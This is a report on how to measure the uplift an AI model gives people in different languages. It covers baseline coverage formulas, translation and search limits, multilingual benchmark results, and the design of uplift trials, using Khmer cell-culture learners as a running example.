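Many manuals and lecture notes are PDF files, which web corpora mostly leave out. Common Crawl reports that formats other than web pages make up only a small percentage of its crawls. It does not run its language detector on them, so its official statistics cannot show how many Khmer PDFs exist. A researcher can use Common Crawl's index to list PDFs on Cambodian university and government sites, then download a sample and read them. Scanned pages need extra work because they contain only images of text.

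Crawlers cannot reach forums that require a login or groups on messaging apps, so no corpus can show how large they are. They could matter a great deal, because students would ask other people about unusual problems. Researchers can ask students and technicians in each country where they go for help, then get permission to test the checklist on a few groups. If Khmer speakers rely on such groups more than English speakers do, a count of web pages makes Sophea's baseline look lower than it is.

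Text corpora also leave out most of what videos teach, since they contain at most a video's title and description. This gap is probably large for hands-on work, given that novices in the Active Site trial rated YouTube above every other resource. Counting videos in each language would have the same problem as counting words, so raters should watch a fixed number of them and try to answer the same 20 questions. They should note which answers they could see on the screen and which they needed the narration for, because Sophea could learn the first kind from a video in any language.

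## From what is published to what a reader can use

If Khmer pages answer 35% of a beginner's questions about cell culture, a Khmer speaker can often find answers to more of them elsewhere. They may read some English, translate foreign pages, search in another language or ask someone who knows. An assessor who counts only material in a person's own language will therefore set the no-AI baseline too low and credit the model with help that people could have got without it. The size of the error depends on how well each route works for technical material.

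### Who reads English

Europe has unusually detailed survey data. The European Commission's *Europeans and their languages* (2024) is based on interviews with 26,523 people across the European Union in late 2023. About 47% said they spoke English as an additional language well enough to hold a conversation. With native speakers included, the share was 95% in the Netherlands and 27% in Romania.

People who can hold a conversation in English may not be able to follow a laboratory handbook, and 27% of those who spoke English as an additional language called their own level basic. *English language knowledge in European-union*, a reanalysis of the survey on the website language knowledge /eu, excludes these people and reports that 35.5% of the EU population speaks English. The share is 55.8% among people aged 15 to 34 and 20.2% among those aged 55 and over, so an assessor concerned with students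 should not use the figure for all adults.

A question about conversation could also miss people who read English better than they speak it. Euronews (2025) reports test results from the education company EF in which reading and listening are stronger than speaking and writing in every EU country.

EF bases its index on an online test rather than self-assessment. More than 2.2 million people took the test in 2024, and the index covers 123 countries and regions. But these people chose to take it, and those who gave their age were 26 on average. EF (2025) acknowledges that this could push scores up or down. It expects scores to be too high where few people are online, because the test misses poorer and less educated people. In a rich country, scores might be too low, since fluent speakers have little reason to take a free English test.

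EF also reports that its scores correlate with those of two established English tests, TOEFL (0.74) and IELTS (0.61). This is weak reassurance, because people choose to take those tests too, often to study abroad. A national average also cannot distinguish a country where everyone reads a little English from one where a few people read it fluently and the rest not at all.

The OECD (2026) plans to publish better data on teenagers' English in April 2027. The data come from an English test that the OECD included for the first time in the 2025 round of PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds. Twenty-two countries and economies took part in the test.

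English proficiency also varies within a country. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, a survey of Colombian biologists, found that proficiency rose with socioeconomic status. A comparison between people who read English and people who don't may therefore partly measure the effect of socioeconomic status.

### The cost of reading in a second language

People who can read English may still read it slowly. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) asked 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities how many minutes they had taken to read and understand the last English paper they read in their field. Among researchers who had published only one paper in English, those from countries with moderate English proficiency, such as Spain, needed a median of 46.6% more time than native speakers.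 Those from countries with low proficiency, such as Japan and Nepal, needed a median of 90.8% more (uncertainty range 60.6% to 125.4%).

These scientists were not slow readers in general. They estimated that they could read the same paper in their first language faster than native English speakers read theirs. The times are self-reported, though, and people had read different papers. Everyone in the survey had also published in English, which excludes anyone whose English was too weak for a scientific career. The penalty is probably larger for beginners, because they also have to learn the technical vocabulary, whereas the Colombian biologists did not find scientific terms an extra burden.

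Slow reading matters most under a deadline. A person who needs 90.8% more time reads about 52% as many pages in the same time. Suppose an English reader has time for 40 pages and a slower reader for 21, and each page has a 5% chance of answering a given question. The English reader has an 87% chance of finding the answer, and the slower reader has a 66% chance. With several weeks instead of a day, both would almost certainly find it.

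### Translating technical pages

Someone who reads no English can put a page through a translation program. How much they learn depends on the language, the program and the type of text, and most published tests don't cover the relevant type.

The largest recent comparison of translation systems is the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems and had people judge the translations for half of the 30 language pairs. Large language models did best. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, notes that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below them on every task. If the no-AI group may use only a conventional translation program, researchers should therefore measure that program's performance, because a chatbot's results would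 overstate the baseline.

The competition used texts such as news, speech and fiction, partly so that people without specialist knowledge could judge the translations. Good scores on these texts do not show that a program can translate a laboratory procedure. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that use similar measures to choose among candidate translations, so rankings based on these scores need extra caution.

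Evidence on technical text in small languages is less encouraging. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) examined medical translations involving Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages spoken in Ethiopia. Errors were most common where the original contained medical terms, descriptions of procedures, synonyms, figurative language or a different word order. A cell-culture protocol consists largely of terms and procedures. Neither rewording the original nor translating through a related language reduced the clinical risk when the translation program was poor.

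*Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes machine translation for 1,600 languages, far more than the competition covered. An assessor should therefore test the translation programs available now rather than rely on results from a year or two ago.

A quality rating still does not show whether a reader could follow the instructions. A translation may read well but give the wrong incubation time, and a beginner would have no reason to doubt it. Even experts may not be able to correct a bad translation. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), which compares three systems on specialised texts, treats the quality of corrections by scientists without translation training as a critical issue.

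A more direct test starts with English pages that answer known items on the checklist. Researchers translate the pages with the permitted program and ask native speakers with no laboratory training to answer the questions from them. If the readers answer 14 of 20 correctly, translation preserves about 70% of the usable information. This is an upper limit on what translation adds in practice, because the researchers have already found the right pages.

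People also differ in how much they use machine translation. In the European Commission's survey, 60% of people rarely or never used it online, compared with 29% of students and 89% of people who had left school by 15. Many of the people who rarely or never used it may have had no need to, and someone with a difficult task would have a stronger reason to try. But a study limited to students would probably recruit people who are better than average at using these tools.

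### Finding the right page

Even where useful pages exist, a search engine may not return them. In *Into the Void*, Nigatu, Abdelkadir and colleagues (2025) studied what people find when they search for health information in Amharic and Tigrinya. Native speakers wrote 465 YouTube queries, and the researchers collected the top ten results for each. The 4,650 results included only 1,560 different videos, partly because the team had worded many of the queries in several ways. Some results were not in the language of the search, and advice on nutrition and religion was prominent. Most of the health information came from individual medical professionals whose credentials were often hard to check.

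Irrelevant results can also be unpleasant enough to make people stop looking. In *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content Instead*, Nigatu and Raji (2024) analysed 9,313 search results as part of a study of sexual content that broke YouTube's rules. Neither study ran the same searches in English, so they cannot show how much better an English speaker would have done. They are still relevant to hands-on tasks, which novices often learn from video.

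To compare languages, researchers need to search for the same things in each. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* translated 500 real English Bing queries into Chinese. This keeps the subjects identical, but the translations reflect what English speakers typed rather than what Chinese speakers would type. Only 10 of the 500 queries concerned the internet, technology or media. For a technical baseline, it would be better to have native speakers write their own queries from the checklist questions. *Into the Void* found that this requires several versions of each query, since people may use a local name for a disease or spell the English name in their own script.

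Anyone searching across languages also has to know which languages to try. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI search agents, which are models that run searches and open pages by themselves, on 200 questions that needed evidence from at least two languages. In one, the agent had to identify a town from a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 69.7% correctly on average, and the worst answered 33.8%. In 65.7% of the errors the researchers could classify, the agent had not worked in all the languages it needed. It had usually tried a wrong language or stopped after finding some of the right ones, and had rarely just stayed in English or the language of the question.

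These models can read far more languages than a person can, so their failures suggest that a reader with perfect translation would still have trouble finding the right information. However, Zeng and colleagues designed the questions to be difficult, and the answer to a question about cell culture is usually available in English, so the error rates do not estimate how often people would fail.

Asking another person is the hardest route to measure, though it can replace all the others. *Into the Void* cites research in which elderly Kenyans relied on relatives to search for health information for them. A student with a bilingual teacher may get similar help. Researchers can ask potential participants whom they would turn to and how much time that person could give, then estimate coverage separately for people with and without such help.

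### The coverage formula

An assessor can combine these routes into a rough estimate of a person's coverage of the checklist. The estimate needs three numbers:

- *o* is the share of checklist items available in the person's own language.
- *e* is the share of the remaining items that they can use in English.
- *m* is the share of what then remains that they recover through translation and search.

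Coverage, *A*, is then

A = o + (1 − o)(e + (1 − e)m)

Suppose *o* is 0.15, *e* is 0.2 and *m* is 0.5 for a checklist of 100 questions. The person finds 15 answers in their own language, which leaves 85. They can use English for a fifth of those, or 17, which leaves 68. Translation and search recover half of these, or 34. In symbols:

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.15 + 0.51 = 0.66

Without translation, *m* is zero and coverage is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32.

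| Source of the answer | With translation | Without translation |
|---|---|---|
| Own language | 15 | 15 |
| English, read directly | 17 | 17 |
| Translation and search | 34 | 0 |
| Not found | 34 | 68 |
| Coverage | 66% | 32% |

The choice of baseline therefore doubles the result, although the person and the web are the same. It affects a model's apparent benefit even more. If a model raised coverage to 90%, the gain would be 24 points over the baseline with translation and 58 points over the one without. The 24-point figure is the better main estimate, because people already have translation programs.

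The formula also shows that better data on *m* would help most. Changing *m* from 0.3 to 0.7 raises coverage from 0.52 to 0.80. Doubling the amount available in the person's own language, from 0.15 to 0.30, raises coverage only from 0.66 to 0.72, because translation would have recovered many of those items anyway. An assessor with a precise count of local literature could still have a poor estimate if *m* were a guess, as it usually would be at present, because the studies of translation and search described above do not measure it.

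Each share must cover only the items left over from the previous step. Sources in a small language are likely to include the basic instructions but lack advice on unusual problems, which is also harder to find in English. Researchers who measured *e* on a whole checklist, including the easy questions, would probably overestimate it.

It would also be a mistake to use the share of people who speak English as *e*, which is a share of checklist items. In a population where 20% read English perfectly and 80% read none, the same *o* and *m* as before give the first group coverage of 100% and the second 57.5%. The average is 66%, the same as if everyone could use English for a fifth of the missing items. But if completing the task takes 90% of the checklist, the English readers have enough information, whereas nobody would if everyone had 66% coverage. Researchers should therefore calculate coverage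 separately for people with different levels of English before averaging.

### When English does not have the answer

The formula assumes that English sources cover the whole checklist, so a fluent English reader with enough time could find every item. This is probably close to true for routine cell culture, but it is a less safe assumption for a technique that engineers developed and documented mainly in Japanese or Chinese.

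The assumption can fail badly for questions about local culture. *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions written in many languages, includes 913 that are not in English. A check found direct English evidence for only 43 of these (4.71%). The check was conservative, and English sources are likely to lack this kind of local knowledge, so the figure for technical material should be far higher.

Relaxing the assumption takes two more numbers. Let *c* be the share of items missing from the person's own language that English sources do answer. Let *r* be the share of items missing from both that the person recovers from other languages. If *m* now refers only to material in English, coverage becomes

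A = o + (1 − o)[c(e + (1 − e)m) + (1 − c)r]

When *c* is 1, this is the original formula. If *r* is 0.3, coverage falls from 0.66 to 0.63 when *c* is 0.9, and to 0.53 when *c* is 0.5. The simple formula is therefore good enough only for subjects that English covers well.

Raters can estimate *c* from the checklist. If they find 15 of 100 answers in local sources, and English sources supply 78 of the other 85, *c* is 78 ÷ 85, or about 0.92. This method fails if the checklist came from an English handbook, because it would then contain nothing that English sources lack. Correcting for *c* also lowers the baseline for English readers, so they could gain from a model trained on other languages.

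### Checking the formula with a timed search

The formula predicts what people could find, and researchers can test the prediction by asking people to look.

Researchers might recruit 40 native speakers with no training in the subject. Participants would first answer the checklist from memory, to separate what they already knew from what they found. They would then have four hours to search, half with a named translation program and half without one. Nobody would have a chatbot or AI summaries. Participants would record the page where they found each answer, and a specialist would mark the answers without knowing which group they came from. The people who estimated *o*, *e* and *m* should not take part, since they have already seen the relevant pages.

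Twenty people per group is enough to detect a large error. If individual scores typically vary by about 15 percentage points around the average, the 95% confidence interval for each group's average extends about 7 points either way. That would distinguish 66% coverage from 50%, but not from 62%.

Comparing the two groups helps to locate any error. Suppose the formula predicts 66% with translation and 32% without, and the groups score 48% and 31%. The estimates for the person's own language and for English look sound, so the error is probably in *m*. Solving for it gives

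(0.48 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.25

which is half the assumed value. If both groups had scored well below the prediction, *o* or *e* would be the more likely culprit. Perhaps the raters had counted pages that ordinary searches do not turn up.

The search records can show why people missed an answer. Participants who never opened a page containing it had trouble searching. Those who opened such a page but answered wrongly had trouble reading it, or the program had mistranslated it. Those who were still working through results when time ran out may have needed longer. Researchers can check whether more time would have helped by recording scores every hour. If the average is still rising at the end, the formula may be right about what people could eventually find but wrong for someone with a short deadline.

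People may also do better than predicted. They may have used a third language, learned from pictures, known about a local forum that the raters missed, or guessed correctly, especially on questions with only a few plausible answers. Asking for the source of every answer separates guesses from real finds, and real finds should raise the estimate of coverage.

Agreement between the formula and the exercise is weaker evidence than it looks, because an estimate of *o* that is too high can cancel an estimate of *m* that is too low and leave the total about right. The same wrong estimates would give a misleading answer for people with better English, or after translation improves. Researchers should therefore compare both the totals and the number of answers found by each route.

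## Measuring what models deliver in each language

The coverage formula estimates what people can find without a model. Uplift also depends on how well the model works for them, and most published scores come from questions in English. The model language gap is the drop in performance when the same task is in another language. The user may write in Khmer, the documents the model needs may be in Khmer, or both. If a model answers Khmer questions badly, Sophea gets less help. If it is bad at finding and reading Khmer documents, Hannah loses access to anything that only Khmer authors have described.

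### The same task in several languages

The simplest test is to translate one set of tasks and run every version on the same model, so that testers can compare the answers pair by pair. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 cell culture questions in English and 70% on the same questions in Khmer. It gets 30 questions right only in English and 10 right only in Khmer. The gap is (30 − 10) ÷ 200, or 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. Using different questions in each language would widen the interval to about 2 to 18 points and mix the effect of language with differences in difficulty. Models also refuse more often in some languages than in others, so testers should record refusals separately from failed attempts.

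*OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to AI agents. In the original English test, an agent handles email, a calendar and other apps on a simulated phone. The Meta team translated the instructions and the contents of the apps into ten languages: German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Seven agents each had three attempts at every task and passed a task if at least one attempt succeeded.

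Every agent did worse outside English, by between 8.8 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 18.4 points (a small open-weight Qwen model). Claude Opus 4.7, the best agent overall, fell from 82.7% to 73.6%, a gap of 9.1 points. Its gap on single attempts was 14.0 points, so it could often do the task in another language but did so less reliably. A user who can recognise a bad answer could recover some of that loss by asking again, but Sophea probably couldn't, because she has little to check an answer against.

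Part of the gap came from the test itself. One task asked for events whose titles began with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used words meaning job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 failed all three attempts in each of those languages. Caciolai and colleagues used AI to diagnose this model's failures, and human reviewers agreed with 91.4% of a sample of 140 diagnoses. The researchers attribute 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation defects and 10% to the automatic checker, which sometimes rejected correct work. If these shares apply to the 14-point gap on single attempts, the model accounts for roughly 8 points.

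Repeating each task helps to tell these causes apart, because a bad translation usually spoils every attempt, while a model's own mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Translation accounted for 59% of failures on tasks the agent never completed in the other language, while the agent's own mistakes accounted for 75% on tasks it completed in some attempts. Testers should run each task several times and ask a native speaker to first review the tasks that fail every time.

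The extra failures came mostly from agents taking the wrong number of actions or writing a poor final reply, and had little to do with getting numbers or categories wrong. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian do not mark plurals and articles as English does, and without those cues an agent may act on several items when the user meant one.

Larger models did not remove the gap. In the Qwen 3.5 family, it grew from 8.1 points in the smallest model tested to 12.7 in the largest. All the scores rose, though, and the gap narrowed slightly as a share of the English score. The published averages imply that the smallest model scored about 55% as high in other languages as in English, and the largest about 60%. All ten languages have plenty of digital text, so the gap could be larger in a language with less, such as Khmer.

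### Tasks written by native speakers

A test translated from English contains only questions that English speakers thought to ask. A Khmer-speaking technician might ask about a locally sold growth medium, or how to keep cells alive through a power cut. Tests written by native speakers can include such questions, but their scores are hard to compare across languages because some tests are harder than others. For this reason, *M-GATE*, which has different grammar questions for each language, does not compare grammar scores between languages.

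One solution is to ask each native-written question both in its original language and in English. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Masked Advantage*, testing about 80 models in 13 languages. They collected multiple-choice questions about local culture, mostly from regional tests, and native speakers threw out poor English translations. The researchers then compared the effect of language on these questions with its effect on general questions that need no local knowledge.

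On the general questions, no model did better in the local language than in English. The gap was largest in Telugu and Nepali, which had the fewest digital resources of the 13 languages. According to the researchers' statistical model, if a typical model answers a general question correctly 80% of the time in English, it would do so only about 54% of the time in those two languages. For a question about local culture, the figure would be about 75%. The local language therefore seems to help a model recall local knowledge, which offsets much of its general weakness in that language. After subtracting the general gap, Zhang and colleagues found a local-language advantage in 98% of model-language combinations.

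The advantage was usually too small to make the local language the better choice. Chinese and French were the clearest exceptions. Questions about routine cell culture are probably more like the general questions, while asking which supplier in Phnom Penh sells a growth medium is more like the cultural ones.

### Evidence in another language

To measure what an English reader gains from foreign literature, researchers keep the question in English and change the language of the documents. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models passages in English and in professional translations into 16 other languages. The questions and answers were always in English. The average score was 0.456 with English passages and 0.078 (about 17%) lower across the other languages. The loss tended to be larger in languages with fewer resources.

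Portuguese, which the researchers used as a high-resource comparison, already lost 0.061. Most of the loss therefore appeared once the passage was not in English, and scarcity of text added little. The scoring may explain part of this, because it counts words shared with an English reference answer, and a model that has read the English passage can reuse its wording. But human judges who had a preference also favoured the answers based on higher-resource languages 61.6% of the time, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

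Finding the document is a bigger problem than reading it. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 830 difficult English questions to answer from a fixed collection of documents, then translated the documents containing the evidence. The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 64.7% with the original English documents and 42.3% when each question's evidence was in one assigned language. About one question in twelve kept its English documents, so the score on the rest was probably nearer 40%.

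Lu and colleagues also gave three smaller agents all the relevant documents, so they did not need to search. The results below are for one of these agents, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

| Language of the evidence | Correct when the agent has to search | Correct when it receives the documents |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43% | 93% |
| German | 28% | 94% |
| Swahili | 17% | 90% |
| Korean | 10% | 86% |
| Yoruba | 7% | 94% |
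| Japanese | 4% | 74% |

Each row covers about 70 questions, and the questions differ between rows, so only large differences are meaningful. When given the documents, the agent did as well in Yoruba as in English, but it rarely found the Yoruba documents by itself. It did worst in Japanese in both columns, even though Japanese has abundant digital text, so the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to how well an agent can search it.

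Extra effort did not solve the search problem. Another agent, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 15.2% both on translated evidence at its highest effort setting and on English evidence at its lowest, although it ran about 14 times as many searches on the translated evidence.

These results suggest that a model can read a German manual for Hannah almost as well as it could an English one if she already has it, but may well fail to find the manual if she doesn't know it exists. The size of the drop may be different on the open web, because the agents relied on particular search tools and the foreign documents were machine translations in which even the names had changed.

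CocoonBench tests agents that search the real web. Zeng and colleagues asked every question in English, in Chinese and in a third language connected with part of the evidence. The best model averaged 69.7%. No language was best for all ten models, and changing the language of the questions changed one model's score by 11.5 points. When agents failed on questions in the third language, they were less likely to have stopped before trying every language they needed, but more likely to have searched in the wrong one. English readers therefore don't necessarily get the best search results by asking in English.

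| Study | Language of the question | Language of the evidence | Whose uplift it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caciolai and colleagues | Ten languages and English | Same as the question | People who do not use English |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13 languages and English | No documents supplied | People who do not use English |
| da Silva and Eicher | English | 18 languages, including English | English readers |
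| Lu and colleagues | English | 12 languages, including English | English readers |
| Zeng and colleagues | English, Chinese and a third language | At least two languages per question | Both |

Models can therefore give uplift across languages to English readers as well as to readers of other languages. Suppose Hannah wants to repair a centrifuge, and English sources answer 90% of the questions on a checklist. The other answers are only in Japanese manuals, which she cannot find or read without help. If a model recovers half of the missing answers, the share of questions she can answer rises from 90% to 95%. If English sources answered only half the checklist, the same model would raise her share from 50% to 75%. Her gain depends heavily on how much technical knowledge is missing from English, and none of these studies measures that.

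### Missing facts and facts a model fails to produce

When a model gives a wrong answer in Khmer, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it from English text and be unable to produce it in Khmer. In the second case, asking in English would help. In the first case, the model needs a document or a search.

Asking every question in both languages helps to separate these cases. Suppose 100 questions give these results:

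| | Right in Khmer | Wrong in Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong in English | 5 | 15 |

The model holds at least 20 facts that it does not produce in Khmer. It may lack the facts behind the 15 questions it gets wrong in both languages, although it could still hold some of them in a third language. *LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that fit this table. Overall success is the share of questions the model gets right in both languages, here 60%. Transfer success is the share of facts known in one language that the model also gets right in the other, here 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. Multiple-choice questions inflate both measures, because a model that guessed every Khmer answer from four options would still have a transfer success of about 25%.

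Guo and colleagues trained six small models on documents in one language, then asked them about the contents in four others. The documents covered recent films, music and sports matches to make sure the facts were new to the models. The models' average transfer success ranged from 57% to 75%.

Estimates of knowledge transfer between languages are much lower when researchers control the training data more tightly. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) further trained a small English model on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned the people and places in the test. For facts it knew in English, the model then chose the right Persian answer from five options 39.9% of the time, compared with 27.5% for a model with no Persian training and 59.7% for one trained on the full Persian text. Only a modest part of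 the model's success in Persian therefore came from what it had learned in English.

Transfer also depended on how common a subject was in English. If its name appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English training text, the model did little better in Persian than a model with no Persian training. For names that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, transfer success was 46–51%.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, looked for the cause by inserting invented facts into the training text, such as a fictional company that sells silver-plated bicycles. When a small English–Arabic model answered questions in one language, training on a fact in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as training on it in the language of the question. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 5.9%.

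Gaber and colleagues suspected that transfer was poor because English and Arabic share few tokens, the numbered word fragments a model uses to represent text. To test this, they trained a model on two identical copies of English that used different token numbers. Facts from one copy did not help at all with questions in the other, so separate tokens are enough to block transfer even when grammar and vocabulary are the same. Using a dictionary to convert Arabic words into English tokens raised the figure for the small model from 0.9% to as much as 12.6%.

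These results seem to conflict with the 57–75% from Guo and colleagues, but the experiments differ in important ways. Guo and colleagues started with models that other developers had already trained on many languages, and some of the answers they tested for, such as the score of a match, look the same in all five languages. Gaber and colleagues trained models from scratch and measured the value of each exposure to a fact instead of the share of correct answers. All the models in these three studies are far smaller than current frontier models.

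Evidence from larger models also points to writing systems. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested five open-weight models on facts that mostly appear in one language. After adjustment for question difficulty and for how well each model read the language of the question, accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question was in the same script as the language the fact came from. Using the same language as well made no significant further difference.

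The script barrier affects English speakers too, for instance when they ask about a Serbian monastery. Part of the problem is that models don't always recognise a name written in a different script. Giving models the key name in its original script raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. Khmer has its own script, so the barrier would affect Sophea's questions whenever the model had learned the answer from English.

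The model language gap may therefore be larger for troubleshooting than for standard procedures. Thousands of English pages explain how to passage cells, but few describe an unusual cause of cell death. If transfer depends on repetition, the model is more likely to give Sophea the standard procedure than the rare remedy. That would limit its help where Khmer sources are probably weakest. No study has tested this with laboratory questions.

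### Translating the question into English

A user can avoid some of these problems by translating the question into English and translating the model's answer back. If *E* is the model's accuracy in English and *t* is the share of correct answers that remain correct despite both translations, the accuracy of this workaround is about *E* × *t*. In the example above, the model scored 80% in English and 65% when asked directly in Khmer. If *t* is 0.9, the workaround gives 72% and cuts the gap from 15 points to 8. If *t* is 0.7, it gives 56%, which is worse than asking in Khmer. The workaround improves accuracy only if *t* is above 65 ÷ 80, or about 0.81.

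Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct test. In most languages, models did at least as well on English translations of native-written questions as on the originals, even though the questions concerned local culture. But native speakers had already removed the bad translations, and the answers were multiple-choice, so nobody had to translate an explanation back into the original language.

In low-resource languages, how well the workaround performs depends heavily on the translator. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports translation quality after texts passed through sequences of languages. For African and South American languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model scored 43.7. For high-resource languages, the best score was 91.0. A single trip from Khmer to English and back should be easier than a longer sequence,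 but a poor translator could still cancel the workaround's benefit.

Bandarkar and colleagues note that the models they tested nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. Even so, the script barrier persisted, so reasoning in English is not enough if the model fails to recognise what the question is about.

People who know some English can also write their questions in English themselves. In *LOST IN TRANSLATION*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested how much weak English affects the quality of the answers. They used a model to turn real requests from Chinese users into English at different levels of fluency, and collected answers from 34 open-weight models. Fluency had several components, such as spelling, vocabulary and how fully the writer developed the ideas, each rated on a four-point scale. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality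 scale for each one-point improvement in a component. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

Weak English in one respect therefore does little harm, but weaknesses in several could add up. A request's content, spelling and punctuation mattered more than its vocabulary or grammar. For Sophea, leaving out what her cells looked like would probably do more harm than a wrong verb ending. But all the requests were for writing tasks, so the effect on technical questions is unknown.

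Testers should score the model both on questions asked directly and on questions asked through translation. If they report only the direct Khmer score, they may understate what a resourceful user could get from the model.

### Whether the gap is closing

The best models now answer general-knowledge questions almost as well in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's score in 14 languages as a percentage of its English score. The table compares the strongest and weakest models in the November 2026 version with those in an October 2025 version, Anthropic's *multilingual support*.

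| Language | Claude Haiku 3.5 (2025 page) | Claude Opus 4 (2025 page) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026 page) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026 page) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 92.5% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 98.5% |

The best model's shortfall in Yoruba relative to English fell from 21.1% to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two pages use different translated versions of the same multiple-choice test, but that difference is unlikely to fully explain such a large change. Anthropic also began reporting the gap between English and low-resource languages in its system cards with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

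Translation has also improved. *M-GATE* finds that average scores for translation involving low-resource languages rose from 0.33 among the earliest models it tested to 0.51 among the latest, and the best models reach about 0.74. Scores for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve. Better translation makes the English workaround more useful, though the best low-resource scores are still well below the high-resource average.

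The evidence is less encouraging for long tasks, in which an agent has to search, act and explain rather than recognise the answer to a multiple-choice question. In the agent tests from 2026, models still did much worse when the user's language or the evidence was not English. None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since.

An assessor can't infer one model's language gap from another's. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found GPT-5.4 best at translation, Claude Opus 4.6 best at writing correct code from instructions in several languages, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite best at writing text in the hardest languages. Models differed most in the languages with the fewest resources. The tests should also cover the models people use. If Sophea has only a small free model, its gap could be several times the best model's, as the difference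 between 87.0% and 98.5% in Yoruba suggests.

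## Running an uplift trial in more than one language

A trial with people directly measures how much a model helps them. Its test scores in Khmer do not show how much it would help Sophea, because she has to ask the right questions, notice mistakes and do the work herself. None of the uplift trials described so far reports results by language, so a team comparing English and Khmer would have to combine methods from single-language trials and multilingual tests of models.

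### Four groups

In the basic design, researchers recruit English readers and speakers of another language, L, and give a random half of each group access to the model. Everyone attempts the same task. This produces four success rates: E₀ and E₁ for English readers without and with the model, and L₀ and L₁ for L speakers.

| Comparison | What it shows | Did random assignment create the two groups? |
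|---|---|---|
| E₁ − E₀ | Uplift for English readers | Yes |
| L₁ − L₀ | Uplift for L speakers | Yes |
| E₀ − L₀ | How far L speakers are behind without AI | No |
| E₁ − L₁ | How far L speakers are behind with AI | No |
| (L₁ − L₀) − (E₁ − E₀) | The interaction effect: whose uplift is larger | Only within each language |

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) gives an example of an interaction, though it compares AI with people rather than people with and without AI. The AI outscored human audiologists by 1.75 points in 30 simulated Chinese cases and by 0.91 points in 28 English cases, an interaction of 0.84 points. The AI averaged 4.48 in Chinese and 4.12 in English, while the humans averaged 2.72 and 3.21. More than half of the interaction therefore came from the humans scoring lower in Chinese, which readers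 could not tell from the two gaps alone. Even with all four averages, they cannot tell whether the audiologists working in Chinese were less skilled, had harder cases or faced stricter graders.

Researchers also have to decide whether to require L speakers to write to the model in L, which many people would not do by choice. *RealityTest* (2026) surveyed 784 people in five language groups and found that most native Hindi speakers used AI in English, while Spanish speakers used it in Spanish. In one group, 86% named the study's language as their main language, but only 13% used AI in it. Requiring such people to use L would measure how well the model works in L, but it could understate their uplift. Letting participants choose, and recording the language of every message, gives a more realistic figure.

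### Nobody can assign a native language at random

Researchers can randomly assign access to the model, but not a participant's native language. English and Khmer speakers also differ in schooling, income and experience with AI. Any of these differences could change how much a model helps, which would confound a comparison between the two groups.

Suppose experienced AI users gain 20 percentage points from a model and beginners gain 10, whatever language they speak. If 80% of the English readers and 30% of the L speakers are experienced, average uplift is 18 points in English and 13 in L. The trial would show a 5-point interaction even though language had no effect. Differences in experience are common in practice. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practitioners in the interviews mentioned earlier also had trouble with participants' uneven familiarity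 with AI.

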